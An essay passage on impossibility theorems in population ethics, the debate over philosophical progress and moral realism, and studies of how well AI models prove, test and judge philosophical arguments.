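In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers measures progress by a higher standard, which is how far the experts in a field come to agree on true answers to its big questions. By his count in 2015, mathematicians had solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved another seven. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* had an answer that all philosophers accepted. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments,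 26% favoured deontology, on which duties can forbid an act that would have the best results, and 24% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

Chalmers's explanation is that mathematicians and scientists can argue from premises nearly everyone in their field accepts, but philosophers rarely can. A philosopher's opponents can usually reject a premise without much embarrassment, so the typical result is "sophisticated disagreement", in which each side learns what else it has to believe. Chalmers calls this a sort of negative progress. Arguments eliminate crude versions of a view and refined versions replace them, but the major views survive. Philosophers agree most readily on negative claims. For example, nearly all accept Edmund Gettier's argument that knowledge is more than justified true belief, but they still disagree about what knowledge is.

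Population ethics fits this description well. Lexical theorists answered Arrhenius with a richer scale of welfare, Thornley made that answer harder to defend, and the lexical view survived by taking on a further commitment about tiny risks. The theorems do have an advantage over most philosophical arguments, because anyone who follows the proofs has to accept them. Philosophers have therefore come to agree that certain conditions conflict, given certain assumptions, but they haven't agreed on the big question of which condition is false.

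Gettier also refuted a theory of knowledge that philosophers could hold, whereas Arrhenius refuted the belief that a certain kind of theory was possible, so philosophers didn't have to give up any existing theory. His result is still worth knowing for people who were looking for a theory of that kind.

Chalmers also counts better understanding, new views and better methods as progress, but he thinks truth has a certain priority and that settling for understanding means aiming lower. Yet some philosophers may have come closer to the truth even if others disagree. In *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, Dellsen, Lawler and Norton distinguish making progress from being able to tell that we have made it. The theorems have led some philosophers to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, which is progress toward the truth if the conclusion is true, even if others remain unconvinced, but a mistake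 if it is false.

### One combination in 32

The gain looks tiny if we count options. Arrhenius's sixth theorem has five conditions, and a person can accept or reject each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Given transitivity, finite fine-grainedness and Thomas's correction, the theorem rules out only the combination that accepts all five. Of the other 31, five reject a single condition and the rest reject two or more.

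The theorem cannot narrow down which one of the five conditions to reject, because for each condition there is a theory that rejects it and keeps the other four.

| Only condition rejected | A theory that does this |
|---|---|
| Egalitarian Dominance | All populations are equally good |
| General Non-Extreme Priority | Maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person |
| Non-Elitism | Maximax, which looks only at the best-off person |
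| Weak Non-Sadism | A critical-level view with a level well above zero |
| Weak Quality Addition | The total view |

These are simple examples and needn't be the best theories of their kind. Knutsson also rejects General Non-Extreme Priority, for reasons unrelated to maximin.

The share of combinations ruled out is a poor measure of what the theorem achieves, because it depends on how many assumptions we count as choices. The theorem rules out one combination in 32, or about 3%. If we count transitivity and finite fine-grainedness as two further choices, it rules out one in 128, or less than 1%, but it is no less important.

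More importantly, the proof rules out the combination most people would like to accept. Arrhenius chose five conditions that are each hard to deny, and only accepting all of them requires no sacrifice. To estimate how much the proof should change someone's mind, suppose a person is 90% confident in each condition and treats the five as independent. Before seeing the proof, this person should be 59% confident that all five are true (0.9⁵). The proof reduces that to zero and lowers confidence in each condition from 90% to about 76%. For someone who began by thinking all 32 combinations equally likely, confidence in each condition falls only from 50% to 48%.

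This calculation also shows why a theorem need not lead people to agree. Suppose Dana has some doubts about Weak Quality Addition and Eli has some about Weak Non-Sadism, and each is 95% confident in the other four conditions.

| Condition | Dana before | Dana after | Eli before | Eli after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Quality Addition | 70% | 30% | 95% | 88% |
| Weak Non-Sadism | 95% | 88% | 70% | 30% |
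| Each of the other three | 95% | 88% | 95% | 88% |

Dana now leans towards something like the total view, and Eli towards something like a critical-level view. They started 25 percentage points apart on Weak Quality Addition and are now 58 points apart, although both learned from the same proof and neither made a mistake. If real philosophers differ in this way, their failure to converge is only weak evidence that they have learned nothing.

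### Is the search futile?

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a much bleaker conclusion, that the search for a general theory of beneficence covering population comparisons is futile. His paper *What do we learn from the repugnant conclusion?* (1996) presents an impossibility theorem with four axioms: universal domain (the ranking covers every possible outcome), the value of total utility, value pluralism (welfare isn't the only thing that matters) and nonvanishing value. The theorem concerns the conflict between welfare and other values, whereas Arrhenius holds those other values equal.

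An example shows how such axioms can conflict. Suppose that art, knowledge and everything else besides welfare can add at most 1,000 points to an outcome, and that each extra drab life adds one point. Then 1,001 drab lives outweigh all the other values together. We could prevent this by letting each extra life add half as much as the one before, so that no number of them adds more than two points. But then each extra life soon adds almost nothing.

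Cowen's conclusion follows if an acceptable theory has to satisfy all four axioms. The search is then hopeless, and proving it could save people decades of work. But someone can also respond by giving up an axiom, so a theorem of this kind shows that a search is futile only for people who insist on keeping every axiom. Universal domain is an obvious candidate to give up, since Arrhenius and his colleagues have described theories that work up to a maximum population size, though those theories have their own problems.

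Another objection is that a result settles nothing if every party can keep its position. Total theorists and critical-level theorists can keep their views, and Knutsson can go on rejecting trades between happiness and suffering. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims the theorems refute these views.

But not everyone can keep their view. Someone who hoped to accept the Repugnant Conclusion and reject the Very Repugnant one now has to give up something else. People who do keep their view may find that it commits them to more than they thought. Critical-level theorists, for example, had long accepted the Sadistic Conclusion, but their theories also violate Weak Non-Sadism, which means facing a harsher version of it. The theorems are perhaps most useful to people who haven't yet chosen a view, who can now avoid spending years looking for a theory that meets every condition.

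### Three responses to the theorems

In a 2009 book manuscript, Arrhenius sets out three ways to respond to the impossibility theorems. We can reject a firmly held moral intuition, accept moral scepticism, or rethink how we justify moral views.

Most of the theories discussed so far take the first course and reject an intuition. This restores consistency, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that we have rejected the right one. In the example above, Dana has good reason to drop Weak Quality Addition, but she should still give it a 30% chance of being true.

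The second response starts from an argument Arrhenius makes after proving his sixth theorem. A moral view is arguably justified only if it is consistent, and our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, so it seems that no moral theory can be justified.

Even if our considered beliefs are inconsistent, it doesn't follow that no moral theory is justified. The total view is consistent, and so are many of its rivals. The argument needs the further premise that a justified theory must agree with all our considered beliefs. But people often revise a considered belief when it conflicts with others, and we don't usually think that this leaves them with no justified beliefs.

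In *Précis Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2017) grants that the theorems may tempt people towards nihilism, the view that moral questions have no correct answers, but he doesn't endorse such scepticism himself. If nihilism were true, we would do nothing wrong by wasting the Earth's resources and leaving future people in misery. He finds this very hard to accept, because any reasonable moral theory should give future people's well-being at least some weight. The claim that future misery matters is much more secure than any principle about trillions of drab lives. So although an unwelcome conclusion can be true, it makes more sense to give up one of the principles than to accept nihilism.

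For the third response, Arrhenius calls for thinking "in radically new terms" and being willing to reject entrenched views that seem reasonable, but he leaves open what the new approach would be. Lewis's picture suggests a modest version, in which we bring our opinions into balance and treat all of them as open to revision. A more radical version is moral particularism, which denies that moral judgements follow from exceptionless principles. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, notes that Arrhenius derives his results from universal principles, so particularists should expect such results.

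Particularism doesn't remove the difficulty, though. Each proof leads from one population to another by a series of comparisons, and a particularist can judge each comparison on its own. If every step seems to be an improvement but the last population seems worse than the first, these particular judgements conflict even if no general principle is assumed.

### Do the theorems threaten moral realism?

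Moral realists believe that there are objective moral facts. Philosophers usually attack this view by arguing that such facts would be very strange, or by asking how they could motivate anyone. Jeff McMahan wrote in 2013 that the problems of population ethics seem to him a greater challenge to realism than any of those arguments, because they suggest that every complete and coherent moral theory may have implications we find intolerable. Larry Temkin reports a related thought from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that if morality is a tool people use, the best tool might be an inconsistent one, whereas a description of real facts can't be both inconsistent and true. Neither Temkin nor Kagan was prepared to abandon realism for this reason.

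Even if every theory is intolerable to us, as in McMahan's worry, it doesn't follow that there are no moral facts. Realists think moral facts don't depend on our reactions, so they can allow that the truth is hard to accept. The more pressing question for them is how we could know these facts if our best intuitions contradict one another.

Moberger examines that question by comparing two cases. In the first, someone proves that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 are inconsistent. We would have no idea what had gone wrong, and we would start to distrust all our arithmetic. In the second, a lottery has a trillion tickets and one winner. We can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose, yet these trillion predictions can't all be true. Nobody concludes that we are bad at predicting which tickets will lose, because we knew from the start that our reasons for each prediction were inconclusive.

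Moberger argues that the conditions in the theorems are more like the lottery predictions. They are principles about all possible populations, so one of them could be false because of an unexpected exception and still be nearly true. Newton's mechanics turned out to be false in this way, and we didn't stop trusting our judgement about falling apples. Some of the conditions were also never beyond doubt. Total theorists reject Quality Addition, the third theorem's condition against repugnant additions, and nobody would be dumbfounded to learn that it was false. Moberger adds that the other four conditions together form an argument against it.

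The lottery comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because someone who predicts that every ticket will lose makes only one mistake in a trillion, while someone who accepts all five of Arrhenius's conditions makes at least one in five, even after philosophers have examined those conditions for decades. Greaves's observation helps, since a single kind of error, about the Repugnant Conclusion and its relatives, would account for every theorem she surveys. The problem would then be limited to judgements about those cases and would not show a general failure of moral judgement.

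Moberger's case is also stronger against the third theorem than against the sixth. As evidence that Quality Addition is controversial, he cites the 29 authors who agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't rule a theory out. Their statement doesn't cover Weak Quality Addition, the corresponding condition in the sixth theorem, though he is right that the total view violates that condition too.

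Two narrower arguments against realism remain. In 2022 Christopher Cowie used the sixth theorem to argue that all moral claims may be false. He relied on a theory that some moral claims, such as "it is wrong to humiliate people for fun", are true simply because of what moral words mean. If Arrhenius's five conditions are also part of the meaning of "good", the concept of goodness is as incoherent as the idea of a round square, and nothing is good or bad.

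Moberger replies that the theory about meaning is much less certain than the claim that torturing people for fun is at least somewhat wrong, which Cowie's conclusion would make false. Also, if the conditions were part of the meaning of "good", denying one of them ought to sound bewildering. Total theorists deny Weak Quality Addition and average theorists deny Weak Non-Sadism. Their opponents think these theorists are mistaken, but don't think the theorists have misunderstood the word.

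Arrhenius suggests the other argument, which concerns non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and not beliefs. Conflicting attitudes matter mainly when they lead to conflicting actions, and the populations in the theorems are so remote from real life that a non-cognitivist might be "justified in worrying less" about them. Moberger answers that worrying less would be nice but is no reason to think non-cognitivism is true. The cases may not be so remote either, as the debate over climate policy suggests.

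Moberger's broadest reply is that if these arguments worked, they would work throughout philosophy. Peter van Inwagen has shown that the problem of free will has the same form. It seems that we can't act freely if either earlier events or chance determines what we do. It also seems that people are responsible only for what they do freely, and that some people are responsible for their crimes. These claims can't all be true, yet philosophers who work on free will keep looking for the false one rather than concluding that their intuitions are worthless.

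This reply works only against people who find a wider scepticism unacceptable. Beebee already doubts that philosophers know much about the questions that divide them, and Moberger himself accepts a limited version of that doubt. But Beebee's doubts concern claims on which able philosophers persistently disagree, and few of them would disagree about how the population of Sweden today compares with the one that lived through the Black Death.

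## What has AI produced on such questions so far?

Philosophers can check whether the proof of an impossibility theorem is valid, even though they may never agree on how to respond to the theorem. This makes impossibility theorems a promising task for an AI system. On most philosophical questions, experts disagree about which answers are right, so developers have little to train a model on or test it against. The mathematics is also fairly easy, and students regularly write harder proofs, but it is difficult to find conditions whose conflict tells people something new.

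### Three proofs by Claude

An online post describes three sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was asked for a new impossibility proof. The guidance differed each time so that the three results would be distinct.

Claude's first result was that appealing to moral uncertainty does not avoid Arrhenius's theorem. The author found this somewhat interesting but intuitively obvious, and a reader explained why. Arrhenius counts any complete and transitive ranking of populations as a theory. If combining several theories produces such a ranking, the combination is also a theory, so it must violate one of the conditions too. Suppose we give the total view a weight of 1% and the average view 99%. Ten people at level 100 then have an expected value of 10 + 99 = 109, while 11,000 people at level 1 have an expected value of 110 + 0.99, or about 111, so this mixture implies the Repugnant Conclusion.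 Combining the theories into an incomplete or intransitive ranking may not help either, since Arrhenius's later theorems relax completeness and transitivity.

The reader also noticed that the proof introduces an axiom called Agreement and never uses it. Claude first wrote that Agreement played almost no role, then that it ruled out a way to avoid the impossibility, and finally that the impossibility held without it. In a second proof about populations, the reader found an axiom meant to cover only pairs of populations that differ by "some fixed bounded amount". But any two finite populations differ by a bounded amount, even if one has ten people and the other ten billion, so the axiom applies to every pair unless it fixes the bound in advance.

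The second session was about a value system with two aims, to maximise welfare and to reduce the most serious complaint any individual has. Claude argued that such a system either violates transitivity or collapses into a single scale. The author thought this uninteresting, because the proof depends only on the definition of complaint minimisation and makes no use of the aim of maximising welfare.

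In the third session, Claude listed five reasonable axioms for the behaviour of an AI agent aligned with human values and proved that no agent can satisfy all five. This is a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen imagined a prude, a libertine and one copy of a racy novel. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it and least like it to go unread. If each has the final say over their own reading, the libertine reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. Yet both prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it. So no society, and therefore no AI agent, can always respect both unanimous preferences and a small sphere of personal liberty.

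Claude pointed out the weaknesses of the second and third proofs without being asked. The author therefore suggested having many copies of a model write dozens of proofs and another copy discard the trivial ones. The reader was less hopeful because they had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, including coming up with proofs and counterexamples. One possible reason is that models learn from a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning, far more than bad mathematics.

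These were quick attempts, and the author checked the proofs only briefly. The reader suspected from Claude's changes of mind that the model hadn't used extended thinking, which lets it reason at length before answering. Models have also improved a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score on its index of general capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first models that reason this way appeared in September 2024. The best models that don't reason this way improved by 6 points a year. So the three sessions are weak evidence about what a model could do in late 2026, especially with many attempts and a good way of choosing among them.

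### Searching every combination of axioms

Computer scientists had been finding impossibility theorems by machine for years, using a different method. In 2011, Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss wrote a program to search for conflicts among principles for ranking sets of objects. Suppose you rank four prizes from 1 (the worst) to 4 (the best). You will receive one prize from a set, but you don't know which one or how likely each is. How should you rank the possible sets? The following four principles look reasonable.

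- Simple dominance: having only the better of two prizes in the set is better than having both, and having both is better than having only the worse one.
- Uncertainty aversion: a middling prize for certain is better than a set containing one better prize and one worse prize.
- Simple top monotonicity: if a set contains two prizes, replacing the better one with something better still is an improvement.
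- Independence: if one set is better than another, adding the same new prize to both doesn't reverse the order.

These principles conflict as soon as there are four prizes.

| Comparison | Reason |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 4} is at least as good as {1, 4} | {1, 2} is better than {1} by simple dominance; add 4 to both |
| {1, 4} is better than {1, 3} | Simple top monotonicity |
| {1, 3} is at least as good as {1, 2, 4} | {3} is better than {2, 4} by uncertainty aversion; add 1 to both |

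By transitivity, {1, 2, 4} would have to be better than itself.

Geist and Endriss automated the search for such conflicts. Four objects, for example, form 15 non-empty sets, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible claims that one set is at least as good as another. Each claim is either true or false, and the principles limit which of them can be true together. A SAT solver, a program that looks for a consistent way to assign true and false, can then determine whether any ranking satisfies the principles. Geist and Endriss also proved that if principles of a certain logical form conflict for a few objects, they conflict for any larger number, so general theorems could be proved by checking small cases.

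The program took 20 principles from the literature, which can be combined in about a million ways, and searched cases with up to eight objects. It found 84 impossibility theorems, some already known and others new.

In 2000, the economist Walter Bossert, whose work on population ethics appeared earlier, and two colleagues published a mistaken proof that exactly one rule satisfies the four principles that conflict in the table. The rule ranks sets by their worst prize and uses the best prize to break ties, but it violates independence. It ranks {3} above {2, 4} because 3 is better than 2. Adding prize 1 to both sets makes their worst prizes tie, so the rule then ranks {1, 2, 4} above {1, 3} because 4 is better than 3. Ritxar Arlegi had reported the error in 2003. An exhaustive search can catch such errors without anyone suspecting them, whereas Thomas had to work through Arrhenius's sixth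 proof to find its mistake.

When a combination of principles is consistent for a given number of objects, the solver can also produce a ranking that satisfies all of them. Economists could see which principles conflict and which are compatible, at least for small cases. But they still had to supply the principles and decide which of the 84 conflicts mattered.

In 2022, Wesley Holliday and three colleagues studied what should happen when a new candidate enters an election. If Ann would have won without Bob, and she beats Bob head to head, it seems that she should still be among the winners when he runs. Otherwise Bob is a spoiler. We would also like every election to have a single winner, but no rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can guarantee this, because some elections are tied. Holliday and his colleagues proved that even much weaker requirements that allow for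 such ties conflict with the condition against spoilers. They used a SAT solver for part of the proof. They also used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to confirm that they had translated the problem for the solver correctly.

Population ethics would be harder to search this way. Several of Arrhenius's conditions require that *some* number of people be large enough to make up for a loss. A search limited to populations of a thousand can't show that no number is large enough, because the right number may be a million. Someone would have to fix the numbers, which makes the conditions stronger and the theorem weaker, or prove separately that the conflict extends to populations of any size.

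### Counterexamples and repairs

A solver can show that conditions conflict, but not whether they express anything people believe. Philosophers usually test that with counterexamples and revise their theories in response. If AI systems could do the same, they might refine theories far faster than people do.

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested whether language models can do this with definitions. They chose 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game", "to lie" and "to forgive", and wrote a simple definition of each. One copy of a model then described a case that the definition gets wrong, another copy revised the definition to deal with it, and the two copies repeated these steps. The instructions forbade revisions that merely list exceptions.

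In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts for ten rounds. In another, three models from different companies took turns at random for 50 rounds. Each version had 120 separate chains, for a total of 1,200 rounds in the first and 6,000 in the second. The models could see all the earlier rounds in half the chains and only the current definition in the other half, but this made little difference.

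Drucker and Mahowald needed a way to tell good counterexamples from bad ones. They and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 cases from early rounds of the Opus chains, and Opus judged the same cases. The five people accepted 32% of the cases on average, while Opus accepted 60%. In 96 of the 108 disagreements between a person and Opus, the person rejected a case that Opus accepted.

One counterexample that everybody accepted was to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun". A stressed professional poker player may not be having any fun, but poker is still a game. In another case, Opus insisted that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists, but four of the five people disagreed.

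The people also disagreed with one another, so their verdicts are an imperfect standard. Opus matched their majority verdict on 68% of the cases, about as often as pairs of people agreed with each other (57% to 78%). Opus's judgements were therefore somewhat informative about which cases were better, though it accepted too many.

For the longer chains, Drucker and Mahowald relied on Opus's ratings. These are the results for the chains in which three models took turns:

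| Measure | At the start | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Counterexamples judged valid | 48% | 9% |

The accuracy of the definitions rose modestly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. Fewer valid counterexamples might have been a sign of success, since a good definition has few, but the models kept producing counterexamples anyway and revising the definitions to fix problems that didn't exist. They also added and removed some conditions more than once. In the chains about what an expert is, for example, the requirement to understand principles as well as facts appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

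The experiment had no comparison group of people playing the same game, and human philosophers might also have run out of useful repairs after a few rounds. Some concepts, such as "game", may have no exact definition. Opus 4.5 was no longer among the best models by the end of 2026. Still, the results suggest a problem with the plan to have one model filter another's proofs. If the judge accepts twice as many counterexamples as people do, it may also pass many proofs that people would find worthless.

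Population ethics has done better than these chains, partly because its objections are proofs. Before revising their view, a lexical theorist can check that it conflicts with Thornley's conditions.

### Judging arguments

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can judge philosophical arguments when no proof is available. They asked models to rate objections, reasoning that people who disagree about a theory can often agree about whether an objection to it is any good. For example, some forms of utilitarianism give no clear answer when the amount of welfare is infinite. That is a serious objection to them, but it is irrelevant to someone who has explicitly limited the theory to finite cases.

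Researchers collected 951 objections to 442 short texts on topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. AI models had written about half of the objections. The researchers rated each objection by hand on how central its target was to the text, how strongly it attacked that target, whether its claims were correct, how clear it was, and how much of it was beside the point. They also gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. A short pair of texts took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

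One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that Aunt Dahlia is never wrong about anything. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody ought to do anything could accept it. It is therefore a mistake to object that this premise already contains an "ought". Three people gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent. A better objection targets the second premise, which commits us to whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks people ought to do. The same three people gave that objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

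Cooper and colleagues compared more than 40 models by how often they ranked two objections to the same text in the wrong order, counting large mistakes more heavily. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models generally did better. Letting a model reason at length first made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy.

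These scores warrant some caution. One researcher, Emery Cooper, provided 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so a model that matched her philosophical judgements would score higher than one that reasoned equally well but didn't match them. A model could also score well by recognising the style of the long objections that the researchers wrote themselves, which are almost always strong.

The same team later built a larger test, described in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which combines three measures. The main one, weighted at 60%, uses 1,461 rated objections. Epoch AI explains that a model's score on this part is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Because the experts don't fully agree, even ideal ratings would score only about 85.

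The second part tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The third part has 407 multiple-choice decision theory questions about situations where someone accurately predicts a model's behaviour or where the model interacts with exact or near copies of itself.

Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score in August 2026, at 73.6, where 0 is random guessing and about 91 is the estimated maximum. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024 with no sign of slowing. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on the main part in about a year.

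So the models that rated Aunt Dahlia's argument in 2025 are a poor guide to what models could do by late 2026. But the index measures how well models judge other people's objections, not yet how well they produce their own. A model might be able to discard dull impossibility proofs before it can think of an interesting one. If so, people could use it in the meantime to check their own ideas.

### From tests to philosophical work

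*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype system for producing philosophy that Clay, a former academic, is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. The system splits the work on a philosophical question into many AI tasks, which include researching sources, developing arguments, examining objections and putting together an overall answer.

Pensatura keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on or challenge them. Each recorded argument lists its premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion. Objections can be made to that claim on its own. The record also separates what an author argued from the system's improvements. This could be useful in population ethics, where the version of a condition often matters. Someone who cites Arrhenius's sixth theorem, for example, needs to know whether a given proof uses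 his original Weak Quality Addition or the stronger form that Thomas's correction requires.

The prototype uses Lean to check formal arguments and has some way of assigning probabilities. Lean could have caught the gap in Arrhenius's proof, but it can't determine whether the conditions are true or whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Those judgements would still depend on the models or the people using them.

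Clay wants "philosophy on demand", fast enough to help with real decisions, such as how much authority an AI company should give a research system that helped design the tests used to evaluate it. For now Pensatura deals only with questions about AI research, though Clay wants it to cover other fields eventually. It processes about two billion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and Clay expects that to rise to hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. Clay is also asking philosophers to help decide what would count as success.

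Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, the philosophy news site that published Clay's post, called Pensatura an interesting experiment but doubted that philosophy is mainly about supplying answers. Other philosophers may share this doubt. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses and discussed what AI could contribute. As they became more familiar with AI, they gave it more credit for formal competence but also drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. The group was small, but if many philosophers react this way, they might accept an AI-generated impossibility theorem and still doubt that a machine can do philosophy.

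AI is already helping to write ordinary philosophy papers. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports Maximilian Noichl's estimate that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. The figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one accepts, and it does not measure quality or show who had the ideas. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that peer-reviewed journals have published articles written by AI, and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals.

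*Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry in 2026, and that in October of that year the company released 337 AI-generated results on open mathematical problems, which took about three hours of computing each on average. Strohmaier (2026) expects AI to drive much of philosophy's future research, but wrote in *AI for Philosophy*, two days after that release, that there was still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

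A competition may soon provide better evidence. Thornley, whose theorem about small risks appeared earlier, and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell invited people to submit essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. The rules allowed some human guidance but required AI to write most of each essay and entrants to explain how they produced it. The judges include Chalmers, Greaves, Nebel and Tarsney, several of whom would be well placed to recognise a new result in population ethics. First prize is $3,000, and a separate $5,000 fund is for creative methods.

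The methods may be as informative as the essays. A winning method could soon be obsolete if it only corrects a weakness of current models, but one that improves philosophical reasoning more generally would be useful with later models too.

AI agents can enter on their own if a human gives a real name and handles the correspondence. Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, reports that an agent calling itself Clips had written an essay of about 2,300 words and asked for help because of this rule. The organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. Since all the entries are largely AI-generated, the ranking alone won't show how the best compares with good human work, but the judges will be able to decide whether any essay contains an idea worth publishing.

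## Would more AI labour in ethics mainly give more negative results?

AI systems already prove hard theorems in mathematics. Suppose they could soon do the same in ethics, quickly and at little cost. A short argument suggests that most of their results would be impossibility theorems:

1. People can check that a set of conditions is inconsistent without accepting any of the conditions.
2. Nobody can prove in the same way which of the conditions to give up.
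3. Labour goes where people can check the results.

Even people who reject Arrhenius's premises, such as Knutsson, can check his proofs. But a proof doesn't settle which condition to give up. Suppose an AI system tries to prove that Weak Quality Addition is false, using the other four conditions of Arrhenius's sixth theorem as premises. Its proof would be the sixth theorem again, and a critical-level theorist, who rejects Weak Non-Sadism, could take it as a reason to reject Weak Non-Sadism instead. Different premises wouldn't help, because any proof that a condition is false also proves that the condition conflicts with the proof's premises, and someone who is sure of the condition can reject one of those premises.

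The claim about where labour goes is a prediction about what developers and researchers will do. If a program can check a model's answers, developers can train the model on millions of problems, and researchers can use its results without trusting it. Few questions in ethics have answers that a program can check. Carlsmith compares ethics with forecasting in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay from January 2026. Nobody can check today's predictions about the distant future, but we can grade older or shorter-term ones. In ethics we can observe which views philosophers come to share, but their agreement doesn't show that those views are right. Strohmaier likewise counts decision theory and formal epistemology among the most promising areas for AI-driven philosophy, because people can verify results there.

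### Sorting every combination of conditions

Suppose philosophers list 20 conditions that each look reasonable, which gives 15,504 possible sets of five. For each set, an AI system looks for either a proof that the conditions conflict or a ranking of populations that meets them all. It might fail on some sets, because populations have no maximum size and it can't check them one by one, but suppose it finds one or the other for every set.

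Suppose also that all the conflicts come from 40 trios of conditions that can't hold together. Each trio rules out 136 sets of five, since there are 136 ways to choose the other two conditions from the remaining 17. The 40 trios therefore rule out at most 5,440 sets, and at least 10,064 consistent sets remain. A philosopher who spent an hour on each would need about five years of full-time work.

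The system could shorten the list by grouping the sets according to the theories that meet them. If the total view meets 15 of the 20 conditions, it meets 3,003 of the sets of five. But a critical-level view might meet a different 15, and then the two theories would be tied. Counting more finely wouldn't usefully break the tie, because replacing a condition that only the total view meets with two weaker ones could move the total view ahead without making it any more plausible.

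Patterns in the conflicts might be more informative. If 30 of the 40 trios contained the same condition, giving it up would remove three quarters of the conflicts, so we might suspect it was false. The condition against the Repugnant Conclusion is roughly in this position, since it appears in some form in every theorem Greaves surveyed. But philosophers were looking for ways to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, so they tested other conditions against that one. An exhaustive search would be fairer, because it would also find conflicts nobody had thought to look for, though it would still depend on who wrote the list.

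### Consistent theories are results too

The same search also finds consistent theories. In the example, it finds a ranking that meets the conditions for at least 10,064 sets of conditions, so the positive results outnumber the negative ones. For some sets, the system might prove that only one family of theories meets the conditions, as economists have done for critical-level views. People can check these results as easily as impossibility proofs. So the argument from checkability gives us reason to expect many formal results, but not mainly negative ones.

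Some of the positive results could matter a lot. Carlson and Thomas answered Arrhenius's dissertation with a lexical theory, but only about 15 years later. A search that included unusual scales of welfare might have found the theory sooner, though someone would have had to think of including them.

Most of the rankings would be worthless, though. The view that all populations are equally good meets four of the five conditions in the sixth theorem, and a program built only to show that those four are consistent could stop there. A characterisation also doesn't remove the need to choose, since anyone who dislikes the theory it singles out can reject one of the conditions.

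### Working on the premises

AI systems could also help people decide which conditions to believe, for example by showing that an intuition is unreliable. If people reject the Repugnant Conclusion only because they can't picture very large numbers, their reaction is poor evidence that the conclusion is false. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, suggests that superintelligent AI wouldn't neglect scale as people do.

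Such explanations are useful only if they discredit one condition and leave the others standing. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that evolution gave us our moral intuitions for reasons unrelated to their truth. If this discredits our reaction to the Repugnant Conclusion, it may equally discredit our reasons for accepting Egalitarian Dominance. We therefore need evidence of an error specific to one condition. Researchers can look for this by removing the supposed cause of the error and seeing whether the judgement changes. Caviola and colleagues found that people asked to think hard resisted a huge population at level 50 less than those who followed their gut reaction, but still resisted it. This is some evidence that haste explains part of the resistance to large populations, but not all of it.

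Measuring people's judgements is another promising use of AI labour. So far, only one tiny pilot study has come close to testing General Non-Extreme Priority. An AI interviewer could explain the condition to thousands of people, check that they understood it, and ask whether they still accepted it once they knew what it implied. If most rejected it, the sixth theorem would be much less troubling than Arrhenius thinks. That finding would be useful without being an impossibility proof, though it would show what people believe, not whether they are right.

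Bentham's Bulldog describes a more ambitious plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple principles. The developers would then see which AI did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask that one the questions whose answers nobody can check.

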